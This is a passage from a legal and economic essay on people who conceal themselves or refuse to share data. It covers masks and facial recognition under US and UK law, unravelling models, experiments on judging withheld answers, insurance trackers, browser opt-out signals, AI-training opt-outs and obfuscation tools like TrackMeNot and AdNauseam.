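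In the United States, people who won't identify themselves also have less protection once a lawful stop has begun. In *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court* (2004), the Supreme Court let states punish a person for refusing to give his name during such a stop. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a shopping centre's guards can usually ask a customer to leave because of her scarf without any suspicion.

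### Whether the law can recognise a protest

Joh's main legal criticism is that the Fourth Amendment gives judges little basis for distinguishing suspicious behaviour from protest against surveillance. The Supreme Court accepts stops of innocent people as a regrettable consequence of police work. But Joh argues that privacy protesters differ from bystanders caught up in an investigation because they deliberately do the thing that attracts suspicion and would have to stop protesting to avoid it.

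Joh uses Wardlow himself as an illustration, a slightly awkward choice because he was carrying an illegal gun and, as Joh concedes, had something to hide. But a court has to judge a stop by what the officer knew beforehand, and until Nolan found the gun, he had seen only a man avoiding the police, who may have been doing so in protest.

The criticism is persuasive as a description of the law but harder to turn into a rule. If judges exempted every act that might be a protest, they would exempt every act on Joh's list, and criminals do all of those things too. A more practical reform would require the police to give some reason to believe that the act is much rarer among innocent people than among criminals. An officer could meet that requirement for skin grafts on the fingertips but not for prepaid phones.

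In *Performative Privacy*, Skinner-Thompson (2017) looks instead to the First Amendment, arguing that hiding in public is often a way of speaking. Someone who wears a hood to obscure her face may be telling whoever runs the cameras that she refuses to be watched. He makes the same argument for face veils and for tools that disguise what people do online. He offers three kinds of evidence. Constant surveillance gives hiding a meaning it would otherwise lack. Governments sometimes treat such acts as messages, and even cite the message as a reason to regulate them. And some people who hide say they are making a statement.

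If courts accepted this, the police would have to treat wearing a hood more like carrying a placard. Skinner-Thompson also hopes the public would then see hiding as part of a tradition of dissent and become less suspicious of it. He claims only that demands for privacy in public are often expressive.

The argument is much stronger for a brightly patterned hoodie than for most other evasion. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), conduct counts as expression if the person meant to convey a particular message and onlookers would probably understand it. The customers who bought Swearingen's printed garments as a statement might pass. The pedestrian would probably fail because onlookers would think she was cold, and a Tor user has no onlookers to understand a message.

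Joh doubts that the First Amendment would limit the police at all, and cites *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. The Court rejected the idea that conduct becomes speech whenever someone intends it to express an idea. The government may restrict even conduct that counts as speech if it has an important reason unrelated to the message. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in 2004 to let New York enforce an old ban on masked gatherings against a Ku Klux Klan group. It held that the masks added nothing to the message of the robes and hoods. New York repealed the ban in 2020.

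The law can also protect an act without forbidding anyone to draw conclusions from it. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), another case that Joh cites, the Supreme Court said that prosecutors may use a defendant's speech as evidence of motive or intent. Prosecutors could therefore use a protester's printed hoodie as evidence at her trial for smashing a camera, even if the hoodie were protected speech that no state could punish her for wearing.

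### Privacy tools as evidence in court

*State v. Levie* (2005) shows that a court may admit evidence of a privacy tool even when that evidence proves little. Minnesota prosecutors accused Ari Levie of trying to get a nine-year-old girl to pose for indecent photographs, and they told the trial judge that his computer contained PGP, a program that encrypts files. The police expert conceded that PGP might be on every new Macintosh, but the appeals court held that the program was at least somewhat relevant to the case.

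If every new Macintosh has PGP, its presence on a Macintosh has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so we can't infer anything about the owner from it. Its use could be more informative, but only with evidence that Levie had encrypted something connected with the crime. The ruling applied a low standard, since American courts admit evidence that makes a fact even slightly more probable. There was also other evidence against him. But a jury that has never heard of PGP may give its presence far more weight than the judge did.

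Seven years later, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, was more careful. Investigators had seized encrypted hard drives from a man they suspected of having child abuse images, and he refused to decrypt them. The government could not show that the drives held any files. The judges compared encryption to a vault, which can hold "mountains of incriminating documents" but may also be empty. They ruled that the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, allowed him to refuse.

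American state courts disagree about when suspects must give up their passwords. In Britain, suspects can use encryption freely until police with the right authorisation demand a password or key. Refusing that demand is itself a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in most cases.

Deleted data, unlike locked data, can't be opened later. Joh cites *DirecTV v. Borow* (2005), a civil case in which a man had used a program called Evidence Eliminator. The court allowed an adverse inference, meaning it could assume the missing data would have hurt his case. That inference is reasonable when someone deletes files he knows a court will want, but not if he had run the program every month for years, starting long before anyone thought of suing him.

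A 2025 American prosecution rests on the same distinction. Federal prosecutors charged an Atlanta man with deleting the contents of his phone to keep border officers from seizing it. The statute requires them to prove that this was his purpose, so owning a phone that can erase itself or having a general dislike of border searches would not be enough.

Investigators have also treated ordinary precautions as signs of conspiracy. In July 2007, German police arrested the Berlin sociologist Andrej Holm on suspicion of belonging to a militant group that set fire to vehicles. One reason was that his academic work used some of the same terms as the group's letters, including "gentrification". Another was that he had met a suspected member without taking his mobile phone, which the investigators called conspiratorial behaviour. Three months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice cancelled the arrest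 warrant because the evidence did not show that he was probably a member. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in 2010.

A French court was more receptive in the "8 December" case, named for the date of the arrests in 2020. Prosecutors accused seven left-wing activists of planning terrorist violence. According to the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, investigators presented the use of Signal, Tor and encrypted disks as "clandestine" behaviour. In December 2023 a Paris court convicted all seven of terrorist conspiracy. Prosecutors had other evidence, including experiments with explosives and one man's time with Kurdish forces in Syria, so the verdict doesn't show that a judge would convict someone just for using Signal. But the use of these tools helped prosecutors make up for not having identified a specific target.

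Leaving a phone at home and having a Signal account are far too common to add much to such a case. Like the hood and the scarf, they are also not independent evidence, because someone who cares about privacy is likely to take several precautions at once.

### The right not to walk past the camera

Britain has no equivalent of *Wardlow* for facial recognition, but it has official guidance on people who want to avoid the cameras. *Where*, part of the College of Policing's guidance, tells forces in England and Wales to put up signs before the area the cameras cover, so that people have enough time "to exercise their right not to walk into the zone of recognition".

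If the police put up a sign so that people can turn back, they can hardly treat turning back as suspicious. The guidance does not mention people who cover their faces and keep walking, although they avoid the same scan. It is also not legislation, and it allows forces to skip the advance announcement when a critical threat leaves no time for one.

English law protects people who simply decline to help. In *Rice v Connolly* (1966), the High Court quashed the conviction of a man who had refused to answer an officer's questions, because citizens have no general legal duty to answer. But the official code on stop and search allows police to infer some things from concealment. In its example, someone on the street at night is obviously trying to hide something, which may, depending on the circumstances, support a suspicion that he is carrying stolen or prohibited goods. Someone who pulls up a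 scarf in front of a camera is hiding his face, which is not a prohibited article.

In April 2026, the High Court ruled on a challenge to the London force's facial recognition policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). One claimant, Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to keep young people out of gangs, had walked past a camera near London Bridge in February 2024. The software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. She had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the police had announced they would use the cameras there, and she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same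 reason.

The claimants argued that the policy gave officers so much freedom over where to put the cameras that it lacked the quality of law. They did not argue that facial recognition was always unlawful or that the police had used it disproportionately. The judges rejected their argument because the policy limited the cameras to defined purposes and places, such as small areas with high crime, and required a senior officer to weigh the effect on people's rights each time.

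In their judgment, Holgate and Farbey said less about avoiding cameras than Carlo would have liked. They repeated an older European ruling that, for intrusive surveillance, the law does not have to let people predict when the state will watch them so that they can adapt their behaviour. They also noted that London's policy goes further by requiring signs and, normally, an announcement in advance. So people can avoid the cameras because of police policy, and the court did not say that human rights law would require this if the police changed that policy.

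Carlo had also given evidence that she had several times seen officers stop people at facial recognition deployments because their faces were covered, as officers had done during the force's early trials. One officer she challenged agreed that people were legally entitled to cover their faces but called it "suspicious activity" that allowed him to try to stop and question them. The judges refused to admit her statement because it concerned how officers applied the policy, and the claim was only about the policy's wording. They did not rule on whether the officer was right.

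Figures in the judgment suggest that his reasoning was weak. Between September 2024 and May 2025, London police scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments. On average, each deployment identified 0.06% of a watchlist of about 15,500 people, or roughly 9 of 13,000 passers-by (1 in 1,400). Even if covering up had the likelihood ratio of 25 from the invented example, a covered person would have less than a 2% chance of being on the list. The true base rate could be higher, since the count leaves out wanted people whom the cameras missed, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

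The force sets a stricter standard for its own software. Its policy tells officers not to treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone, and to make further enquiries. Yet only 2.1% of the alerts between January and early September 2024 were false. If an officer may not detain someone on an alert that reliable, it would be odd to let him detain a woman on a suspicion based on her scarf, which is probably wrong about 98 times in 100. He may still speak to her, as he may to anyone, but she is free to walk away.

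The ruling is narrow. William Page, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, points out that the judges did not decide whether London's use of the cameras was necessary, whether it discriminated against ethnic minorities, or how the policy would apply to permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the appeal. Even if he wins, the court may not settle whether police can treat a covered face as suspicious, because the original claim did not raise that question.

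### Laws that ban concealment

A legislature can make concealment itself a crime, so that an officer doesn't have to infer why someone covered her face.

| Law | What it forbids | Main limit or excuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, section 60AA (England and Wales) | Keeping a covering on after an officer in an authorised area demands its removal | The officer must reasonably believe that its main purpose is to hide the wearer's identity | In force |
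| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 157 (England and Wales) | Wearing or using an item that conceals identity in a designated area around a protest | Health, religious observance or work | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK number-plate rules | Driving with an obscured plate, or one treated so that it is harder to read or photograph | For an obscured plate, the driver took all practicable steps to keep it readable | In force |
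| Florida's 2025 number-plate law | Knowingly covering a plate so that cameras cannot record it | The driver must have acted knowingly | In force since October 2025 |
| Power sought by the Scottish Police Federation | Refusing to uncover when police suspect involvement in crime or serious disorder | Religious, cultural, medical and occupational reasons | Proposal only |

The government's factsheet on the new English offence, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, explains that ministers thought the 1994 power was too weak because a protester could take off a mask when an officer told him to, then put it back on in another street. Under the new law, an inspector can designate an area for up to 24 hours, and a superintendent can add another 24. The inspector must reasonably believe that a protest is happening or may happen there, that it has involved or is likely to involve crime, and that the designation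 would help to prevent or limit that crime. The police must also take all reasonable steps to tell the public. Anyone who conceals their identity in the area risks a month in prison, a fine of up to £1,000, or both.

The offence is much broader than its stated aim, which is to stop protesters from hiding to escape conviction. It applies to everyone in the area, including someone on her way home from work, and prosecutors don't have to show that she meant to hide or planned to commit any other crime. The factsheet says the offence won't apply to people who cover up for a different purpose, "such as" health, religion or work, but the Act itself contains only those three defences. If the London pedestrian walked through a designated area in January, she could not simply say that she was cold, though she might argue that keeping warm was good for her health. If she said that she objected to facial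 recognition, she would have no defence.

She would also have to prove her defence. The same Act bans fireworks and flares at protests, but a person caught with a flare can offer any reasonable excuse. Once there is enough evidence to raise that excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it. This makes carrying a flare easier to excuse than wearing a scarf. Courts may lighten her burden by interpreting "prove" more leniently, as they have with some other statutes.

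The Act also fails to define concealment. An officer without a camera will probably judge it by eye, so he may enforce the law against someone whose scarf doesn't stop the software but not against someone whose dusty goggles do.

Protesters may challenge the offence under the European Convention on Human Rights. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025), written while the power was still in a bill, notes that an officer need only find a designation "expedient". The Convention sets a harder test, allowing restrictions on peaceful assembly only when they are "necessary in a democratic society". In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a stop-and-search power that let officers act on a hunch. The mask power is less open-ended, because the inspector needs reasonable grounds and the designation covers a limited place and time.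 A challenge to a particular designation, such as one that covered a large peaceful march because of a few expected offences, seems more promising than a challenge to the whole law.

Greenpeace UK has criticised the new law for giving peaceful protesters more ways to become criminals, according to Byline Times' *Masks, Flares and Climbing Statues* (2026). The government would reply that the areas are small and temporary and that masked offenders are hard to convict. Both points have some force, but when an inspector predicts that a few people will break the law, everyone else nearby loses their anonymity too. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Talley*, when it refused to let a city make every leafleteer identify themselves in order to trace the dishonest ones.

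Bans on covering number plates are easier to justify, because a hit-and-run victim may need the plate to trace the driver. British rules forbid anything that makes a plate harder to read by eye or to photograph, so they would apply to a clear sticker like Benn Jordan's. In Florida, hiding a plate is a misdemeanour, but using a device to hide it in order to commit a crime or escape afterwards is a felony. The state can therefore keep plates readable without assuming that everyone who covers one is involved in another crime.

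Facial recognition can itself create pressure for such laws. In August 2026, the Scottish Police Federation, which represents officers, called for more power to remove face coverings. Police Scotland had not yet decided whether to use live facial recognition. Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings* reports that the federation's general secretary, David Kennedy, saw "little point" in spending millions of pounds on the technology if criminals could simply wear masks. His call followed a summer of disorder involving masked demonstrators.

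The power he described would apply only to people the police already suspect of crime, violence or serious disorder, making it much narrower than the English offence. But it would not solve the problem he raised, because live facial recognition is supposed to find wanted people in a crowd, and the police cannot know which masked people are wanted until they see their faces. For the cameras to work against masks, officers would need the power to unmask people they had no other reason to suspect, or permission to treat the mask itself as grounds for suspicion.

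## Opt-outs and refusals to share data

Some laws ban concealment, but others give people an official way to opt out. A traveller at an American airport, for example, can ask the security officer to check her passport by eye instead of scanning her face. The officer doesn't have to infer that she is avoiding the camera, because she has told him. He may still wonder what she has to hide, and economists have a well-known argument that people who withhold information usually have bad news.

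### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which a seller knows how good a product is and the buyer does not. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. Sellers with the best products disclose their quality to get a better price, so buyers expect less of those who stay silent. That gives sellers with fairly good products a reason to disclose too, and so on until only sellers with the worst products have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

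The same thing can happen in car insurance. Suppose five drivers look identical to their insurer, but Ann's claims cost an average of $200 a year, Ben's $400, Cara's $600, Dan's $800 and Eve's $1,000. Each driver knows their own average. The insurer offers a tracker that measures each driver's risk exactly, and it charges everyone who refuses the tracker the average cost of the refusers.

| Round | Still refusing | Price for refusers | Who would save by accepting |
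|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan, Eve | $600 | Ann and Ben |
| 2 | Cara, Dan, Eve | $800 | Cara |
| 3 | Dan, Eve | $900 | Dan |
| 4 | Eve | $1,000 | Nobody |

Cara has no reason to accept the tracker in the first round, when she would pay $600 either way, but once Ann and Ben have accepted it, refusing costs her an extra $200. By the end, only Eve still refuses, so refusing identifies her. The insurer only charged each group what that group costs and never set out to punish anyone.

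*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applies this argument to personal data. Cheap sensors and online records let people prove good things about themselves, such as careful driving or a clean drug test, in return for a discount or a better chance of a job. Anyone who refuses may then seem to be hiding something. One example is Global Rainmakers, which was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León. Convicted criminals had to register, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer because the scanners were convenient. An executive said that once masses of people had joined, "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

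This is awkward for privacy law, which mostly tries to give people control over their data. Dan has complete control over his, but if he refuses the tracker, he pays the same price as Eve, which is $100 a year more than he costs. Peppet concludes that a right to refuse may be worth little without limits on what happens to people who use it. He considers rules that would stop companies from asking for the information, stop people from offering it, or stop companies from using it.

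### What can stop the unravelling

The argument relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that drivers know their own risk, that the tracker measures it reliably, and that the insurer draws the right conclusion from a refusal. It also assumes that accepting the tracker involves no expense or inconvenience, and that no driver values privacy for its own sake.

Suppose the tracker is a nuisance that each driver would pay $150 a year to avoid. Ann, Ben and Cara still accept it, because each saves at least $200. Dan would save only $100, so he and Eve keep refusing and pay $900 each.

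A preference for privacy has a bigger effect if safe drivers have it. Suppose the tracker bothers only Ann, who would pay $500 a year to avoid it. Ben accepts it, and then Cara does. Ann, Dan and Eve each pay their average cost of about $667. Dan would pay more if he disclosed his risk, so the unravelling stops there. The insurer can no longer tell whether a customer who refuses is its safest or its most dangerous. Ann pays an extra $467 a year for her privacy, and most of that money subsidises Eve.

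Lin (2021) reports in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* that people like Ann exist. Refusers are hard to study because nobody knows what they are hiding. Lin got round this by first giving people an ordinary market research survey, which asked about their income, family and plans to buy digital devices. She asked only afterwards whether they would share each answer with a smartwatch company, usually in return for better odds of winning a gift card. She therefore had the answers of people who refused to share them. Her main analysis covers 2,583 participants.

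In one version, the reward didn't depend on the answers, so participants had nothing to lose financially by sharing, but many still refused. Without a reward, only 36% shared their income and 29% shared information about their children. A reward worth about 33 cents per answer raised these figures to 56% and 53%. Lin estimated that participants valued keeping an answer private at $0.14 to $2.37 on average, depending on the question, though some valued it at more than $5.

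In the other version, the company paid more to people who had high incomes and planned to buy a device. By the standard argument, poorer people and those with no plans to buy should have withheld that information. People with no plans to buy did tend to withhold it, but wealthier people were more likely to withhold their income, because they also tended to care more about privacy. Lin then calculated that a company would gain only slightly by using refusals to set prices, because it still couldn't tell how refusers differ from each other.

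The stakes were small and the company was fictitious. Lin's participants had also joined a panel that pays people to answer surveys, so they may care less about privacy than most people do. That would make her estimates of the value of privacy too low.

### How people judge someone who won't answer

Unravelling also depends on how people react to silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game much like the example of the five drivers. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player or sent nothing. The second player guessed the number. The second player earned more if the guess was accurate, and the sender earned more if it was high. In theory, senders should reveal every number except 1, and anyone who receives nothing should guess 1.

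In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many guesses about the withheld numbers were too high. The senders had predicted this fairly accurately, so withholding a 2 could be sensible. The players made these mistakes when they did not get repeated feedback. An insurer that sees its customers' claims every year might learn to be more sceptical, but a guard who never finds out whether he was right can't learn this way.

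A later experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, let senders disclose two facts instead of one. Senders then revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious of whatever they left out, but receivers were no more suspicious than before.

People can be too generous in guessing what someone is hiding and still judge that person harshly for hiding it. The Harvard researchers Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton showed this harshness in a series of experiments published in PNAS in 2016. *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information*, in Discover Magazine, describes how the experiments worked. In the first, participants chose between two possible dates who had filled in a questionnaire about bad behaviour, such as stealing or not telling a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. One had given the same answer to all five questions. The other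 had given that answer to three and ticked "Choose not to answer" for two. Almost 80% preferred the person who had answered every question. This held even when that person had admitted to doing all five things frequently, so the other could not have been worse.

In another experiment, 89% of participants would rather hire a job applicant who admitted that their lowest exam grade was an F than one who declined to say. In Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), John explains that participants guessed the hidden grade was significantly higher than an F, but considered the applicant who withheld it less trustworthy. The theory of unravelling would instead lead us to expect them to reject that applicant because they assumed the worst about the grade.

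That judgment also affected how much money people entrusted to others. Each participant received $5 and could send some of it to a partner. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Participants sent less to partners who had declined to answer personal questions. But John says the researchers had randomly assigned who would decline and who would answer, so declining was no evidence of dishonesty.

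Participants also marked down people whose answers were missing because of a computer glitch, though less severely than people who had chosen not to answer. Anyone whose staff review incomplete records should worry that a reviewer may hold a blank field against someone even when a faulty form caused it.

John limits the finding to situations where people expect an answer, such as a direct question on an application form. It is probably not very relevant to a browser setting that no human sees. It is more relevant to the airport case, because the officer has just asked the traveller to look at the camera.

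### Drivers who refuse a tracker

The best evidence on what refusal reveals in a real market comes from an American car insurer that offered new customers a small tracking device. Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million of the insurer's drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. The device recorded behavior such as night driving and hard braking for up to six months. Drivers who accepted it got an immediate discount, averaging 4.6%, and could earn another at renewal if they drove well.

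Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring, as the theory predicts. Drivers who completed the monitoring made 22% fewer claims in the following period than unmonitored drivers. The volunteers also became about 30% safer while they were monitored, but that explained only 64% of the difference between the two groups during monitoring, and the rest was due to safer drivers signing up.

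Only 10 to 20% of drivers completed the programme. If 15% did and they made 22% fewer claims than the rest, the average driver made 0.15 × 0.78 + 0.85 × 1, or about 0.967, times as many claims as the average refuser. Refusers therefore made only about 3% more claims than the average driver. When most people refuse, a refusal is weak evidence, even if the people who agree are clearly different.

Agreeing to be monitored didn't prove that a driver was safe either. The best-scoring fifth of volunteers later made 60% fewer claims than the unmonitored drivers, but the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more. Some of the drivers in that worst group must have misjudged their own driving or hoped the device would not detect how badly they drove.

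Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would pay $93 to avoid being monitored. That figure includes the effort of driving carefully and the bother of making a decision, so it reflects more than the value of privacy. On the average six-month premium of $632, the sign-up discount was worth about $29 and the average renewal discount of 7% about $44. A typical volunteer would have had to stay for two renewals before the discounts added up to more than $93.

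The insurer didn't raise prices for unmonitored drivers when it introduced the device, and it would have struggled to because they could switch to a competitor. In a later version of the paper, Jin and Vasserman (2021) say that drivers' reluctance and this competition kept the unmonitored group from unravelling. That protection depends on the market, and Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* says that many American insurers now push customers to accept monitoring, with discounts of up to 30 or 40%. If every insurer does this and most safe drivers accept, refusing will become more expensive and a stronger sign of risky driving.

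### Rules against punishing refusal

A discount for sharing data and a penalty for refusing can produce the same prices. An insurer can charge $600 and take $100 off for drivers who accept a tracker, or charge $500 and add $100 for those who don't. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of Jin and Vasserman's work, treats discounts and surcharges as two ways to recruit drivers. Because the two can be equivalent, it is hard to write a rule that bans only the penalty.

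California's consumer privacy law tries to prevent retaliation against people who opt out. Under the California Civil Code's *Consumers’ Right of No Retaliation Following Opt Out or Exercise of Other Rights* (2023), a business may not deny people goods or services, charge them more or give them worse service because they used their privacy rights, or suggest that it will. The law also protects employees and job applicants from retaliation.

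However, the same law lets a business vary its price or quality if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the business. A shop can therefore run a loyalty scheme that pays customers for their data, as long as the terms are not coercive. If a customer's data earn a shop $10 a year, the exception might justify a $10 discount for sharing them but not a $200 charge for refusing. The shop has to estimate that value itself, so it has some room to make refusal expensive.

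The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no equivalent list of forbidden penalties, but it gives people a right to object when an organisation uses their data without consent, on the grounds of a legitimate interest or a public task. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. People can object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the organisation must always stop.

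Some opt-outs require a person to give reasons relating to her own situation, which can force her to disclose more than she is trying to withhold. A woman who wants a company to stop publishing her address may have to explain that her former husband is looking for her. The company should use that explanation only to decide on her objection.

Where an organisation relies on consent instead, the GDPR does not treat consent as free if a person can't refuse without suffering for it. The EU's highest court applied this to Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2023. It held that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service, but that Meta could charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent service "if necessary".

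### Opting out through a browser

Asking thousands of websites one at a time to stop selling one's data is impractical, so Global Privacy Control automates the request. A user turns it on once, and her browser adds a short message to every page request, telling the site not to sell or share her data. It does not stop the site from collecting data for its own use.

California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat opt-out messages sent by a person's browser as valid. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims that, among other things, it had ignored such messages. California's Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer a setting that sends them from January 2027.

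Some browsers, such as Brave, send the signal by default, and even a user who turned it on deliberately is only asking the site to obey the law. A fraud detection program that raises a user's risk score for sending the signal treats a legal request as a sign of fraud, and might also break California's ban on retaliation if the higher score leads to worse service.

An opt-out signal can make its sender easier to track through fingerprinting. A website that can't store a cookie on someone's computer may still recognise her by combining details such as her browser version, screen size, language and time zone, and the signal is one more detail to add. Rarer details help more. A detail shared by a fraction *p* of users provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, and about 20 bits are enough to pick out one person in a million.

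If 1% of users send the opt-out signal, sending it provides about 6.6 bits of identifying information, while not sending it provides about 0.01. If a site has used other details to narrow a visitor down to 200 people, the signal could reduce that to two. If half of all users sent it, it would provide one bit and leave 100 people. These figures assume the signal is unrelated to the other details. In a browser that always sends it, the signal adds no information beyond the browser's name.

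This problem helped end an earlier signal called Do Not Track, which most websites ignored. Apple removed it from Safari in 2019 to keep trackers from using it for fingerprinting. An opt-out signal becomes less revealing and less suspicious as more people use it, so the new browser law may protect the signal's existing users as well as new ones.

### Declining a face scan at the airport

Two US agencies scan faces at airports, with different rules on refusal. At security checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares a traveller's face with the photograph on her identity document. The scan is optional. Under TSA policy, if she declines, an officer checks the document by eye and she keeps her place in the queue. Customs and Border Protection photographs people entering and leaving the country. US citizens can decline, but since December 2025 a federal rule has let the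 agency require photographs from almost all foreigners.

Declining a face scan at the checkpoint doesn't defeat a security control, because an officer still checks the traveller's identity. An impostor carrying another person's passport might prefer a tired officer to a camera, so a refusal could be some evidence of fraud. But travellers who dislike face scans are probably far more numerous than impostors. If 1% of the roughly 2.5 million people screened on a typical day declined, there would be 25,000 refusals. The agency would gain more from training its officers to compare faces well than from suspecting everyone who declines a scan.

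Travellers who are allowed to refuse a face scan at a US airport can still find it hard to do so. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Customs and Border Protection's signs about facial recognition were sometimes missing or out of date and did not always explain how to decline. Senator Jeff Merkley told The Washington Post in 2023 that when he refused a scan at an airport near the capital, an officer warned him of a significant delay. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group critical of facial recognition, collected travellers' accounts for its 2025 report *Comply to Fly?* Many of these travellers said nobody had told them the scan was optional, and some described hostility when they declined.

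People who had a bad experience were more likely to send the group an account, so the report can't show how often officers behave this way. When they do, they probably discourage travellers who only mildly dislike cameras, as police questioning might on a London street.

### Keeping work out of AI training

European copyright law lets companies copy material that they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which includes at least some AI training, unless the copyright owner has opted out. For material on the public web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Research organisations working for scientific purposes can mine the material even if the owner objects. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

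Website owners usually opt out with robots.txt, a public file that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone. The file applies only to the site it is on, so a photographer can use it to cover her own site but not copies of her pictures elsewhere. It also stops only programs whose operators choose to obey it.

A German case shows how a clear refusal can still fail. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had used one of his pictures to build a dataset for AI training. The terms of use on the picture agency's website banned automated programs in words any reader would have understood. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 because it was doing research, but suggested that a ban in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since AI can now read such text. In December 2025 an appeals court also ruled for LAION, and held that the ban had not been machine-readable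 by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

Refusals to share data are common, and the motive is usually obvious. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that, within about a year, websites had barred AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the text from the most important sources in one widely used training dataset. Newspapers and other publishers usually want payment, or don't want a chatbot to replace them. An AI company has no reason to treat such a site as hostile. Some people start poisoning their data when companies ignore their opt-outs, which gives companies a reason to obey opt-outs.

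### What an operator may record

An operator has to keep a record of a refusal in order to respect it. California generally makes a business wait 12 months before asking someone who has opted out to change her mind, which requires knowing who opted out and when. State regulations require businesses to keep records of opt-out requests for at least 24 months, and forbid using them for anything except record-keeping and improving compliance with the privacy law. This is a sensible rule for operators elsewhere too.

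The record of a refusal should contain the date, what the person refused, how she refused it, whether the operator complied, and no more about her than necessary. An email address is enough to keep someone off a mailing list, whereas Clearview AI demanded an identity document, so people had to give it more data to protect what it already had. Excluding a face from a recognition system is harder, because the operator may need to keep a template of the face to recognise and discard new pictures of it. The operator should store that template separately and use it only for exclusion.

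An operator should also record why a field is empty. "Refused", "not asked" and "sensor failed" mean different things, and a reviewer who sees only a blank may make the same mistake as the participants who marked people down for a computer glitch. The operator should not fill a refused field with the worst possible value, as a strict reading of the unravelling argument would suggest. An insurer without a customer's driving data can price the policy from her age, car and claims history, as it did before it had trackers.

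Software may improperly treat a refusal to share data as a sign of risk, even if no one programmed it to. Many machine-learning models use missing values as information, so a model trained on past insurance claims could learn to raise the price for people who refused to answer a question. An engineer can check for this by giving the model two records that differ only in whether the field reads "refused" or "not asked". If the "refused" record gets a higher risk score, the model is penalizing the refusal itself.

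## Obfuscated and poisoned data

People who can't stop a company from collecting data about them can still make the data less useful. They might search for things that don't interest them, click on advertisements at random or alter a picture before posting it. These tactics usually involve giving somebody false information, so they are harder to defend than an opt-out and easier to mistake for an attack.

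### Decoy searches

*The Fantasy of Opting Out*, an extract adapted from Brunton and Nissenbaum's book on obfuscation, describes an ordinary woman in a large city. Cameras film her all day, and her phone, subway pass and shopping accounts record much of the rest. In theory she has agreed to most of this, but refusing would mean doing without many kinds of credit and insurance, waiting longer at toll booths and paying more for groceries. She also can't see what happens to her data. She may know a camera is filming her without knowing who will watch the recording, or what better software might find in it ten years later.

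Obfuscation suits her because it doesn't require the collector's cooperation. Brunton and Nissenbaum compare it to the decoys that some spiders build in their webs. These are poor copies of the spider, but they can distract a wasp for a second or two while the spider escapes.

TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum and the programmer Daniel Howe released in 2006, applies this idea to web searches. It keeps sending the search engine decoy searches to make the user's real ones harder to pick out. How well this works depends on how closely the decoys resemble real searches. If a user makes 20 searches a day and the program adds 180 decoys, only 10% of the searches in her record are real. But if the search engine can recognise 99% of the decoys and wrongly discards one real search, it keeps 19 real searches and about 2 decoys, so about 90% of what remains is real. In 2010 Sai Teja Peddinti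 and Nitesh Saxena showed that a search engine with a short history of someone's earlier searches could defeat TrackMeNot with standard machine-learning software.

### Clicking on every advertisement

Howe and Nissenbaum later helped create AdNauseam, a browser extension that hides advertisements and clicks on them in the background, so an advertising network records the user as interested in everything. By default, the extension makes an exception for websites that promise to honour the Do Not Track signal.

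Howe and Nissenbaum, in *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, give two reasons for clicking on ads instead of simply blocking them. A blocker protects only the person who installs it, whereas false clicks make the ad network's data about everyone less accurate and therefore less valuable. Clicking is also a protest against tracking, while the industry tends to interpret ordinary ad blocking as a complaint about ugly ads.

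These aims conflict, because a protest works best if the network notices it, and a network that notices can discard the false clicks. Users can choose what proportion of ads the extension clicks on. If someone sets it to click on all of them, the network will probably detect it. The network may then stop profiling her, but its data about other people will be as accurate as before.

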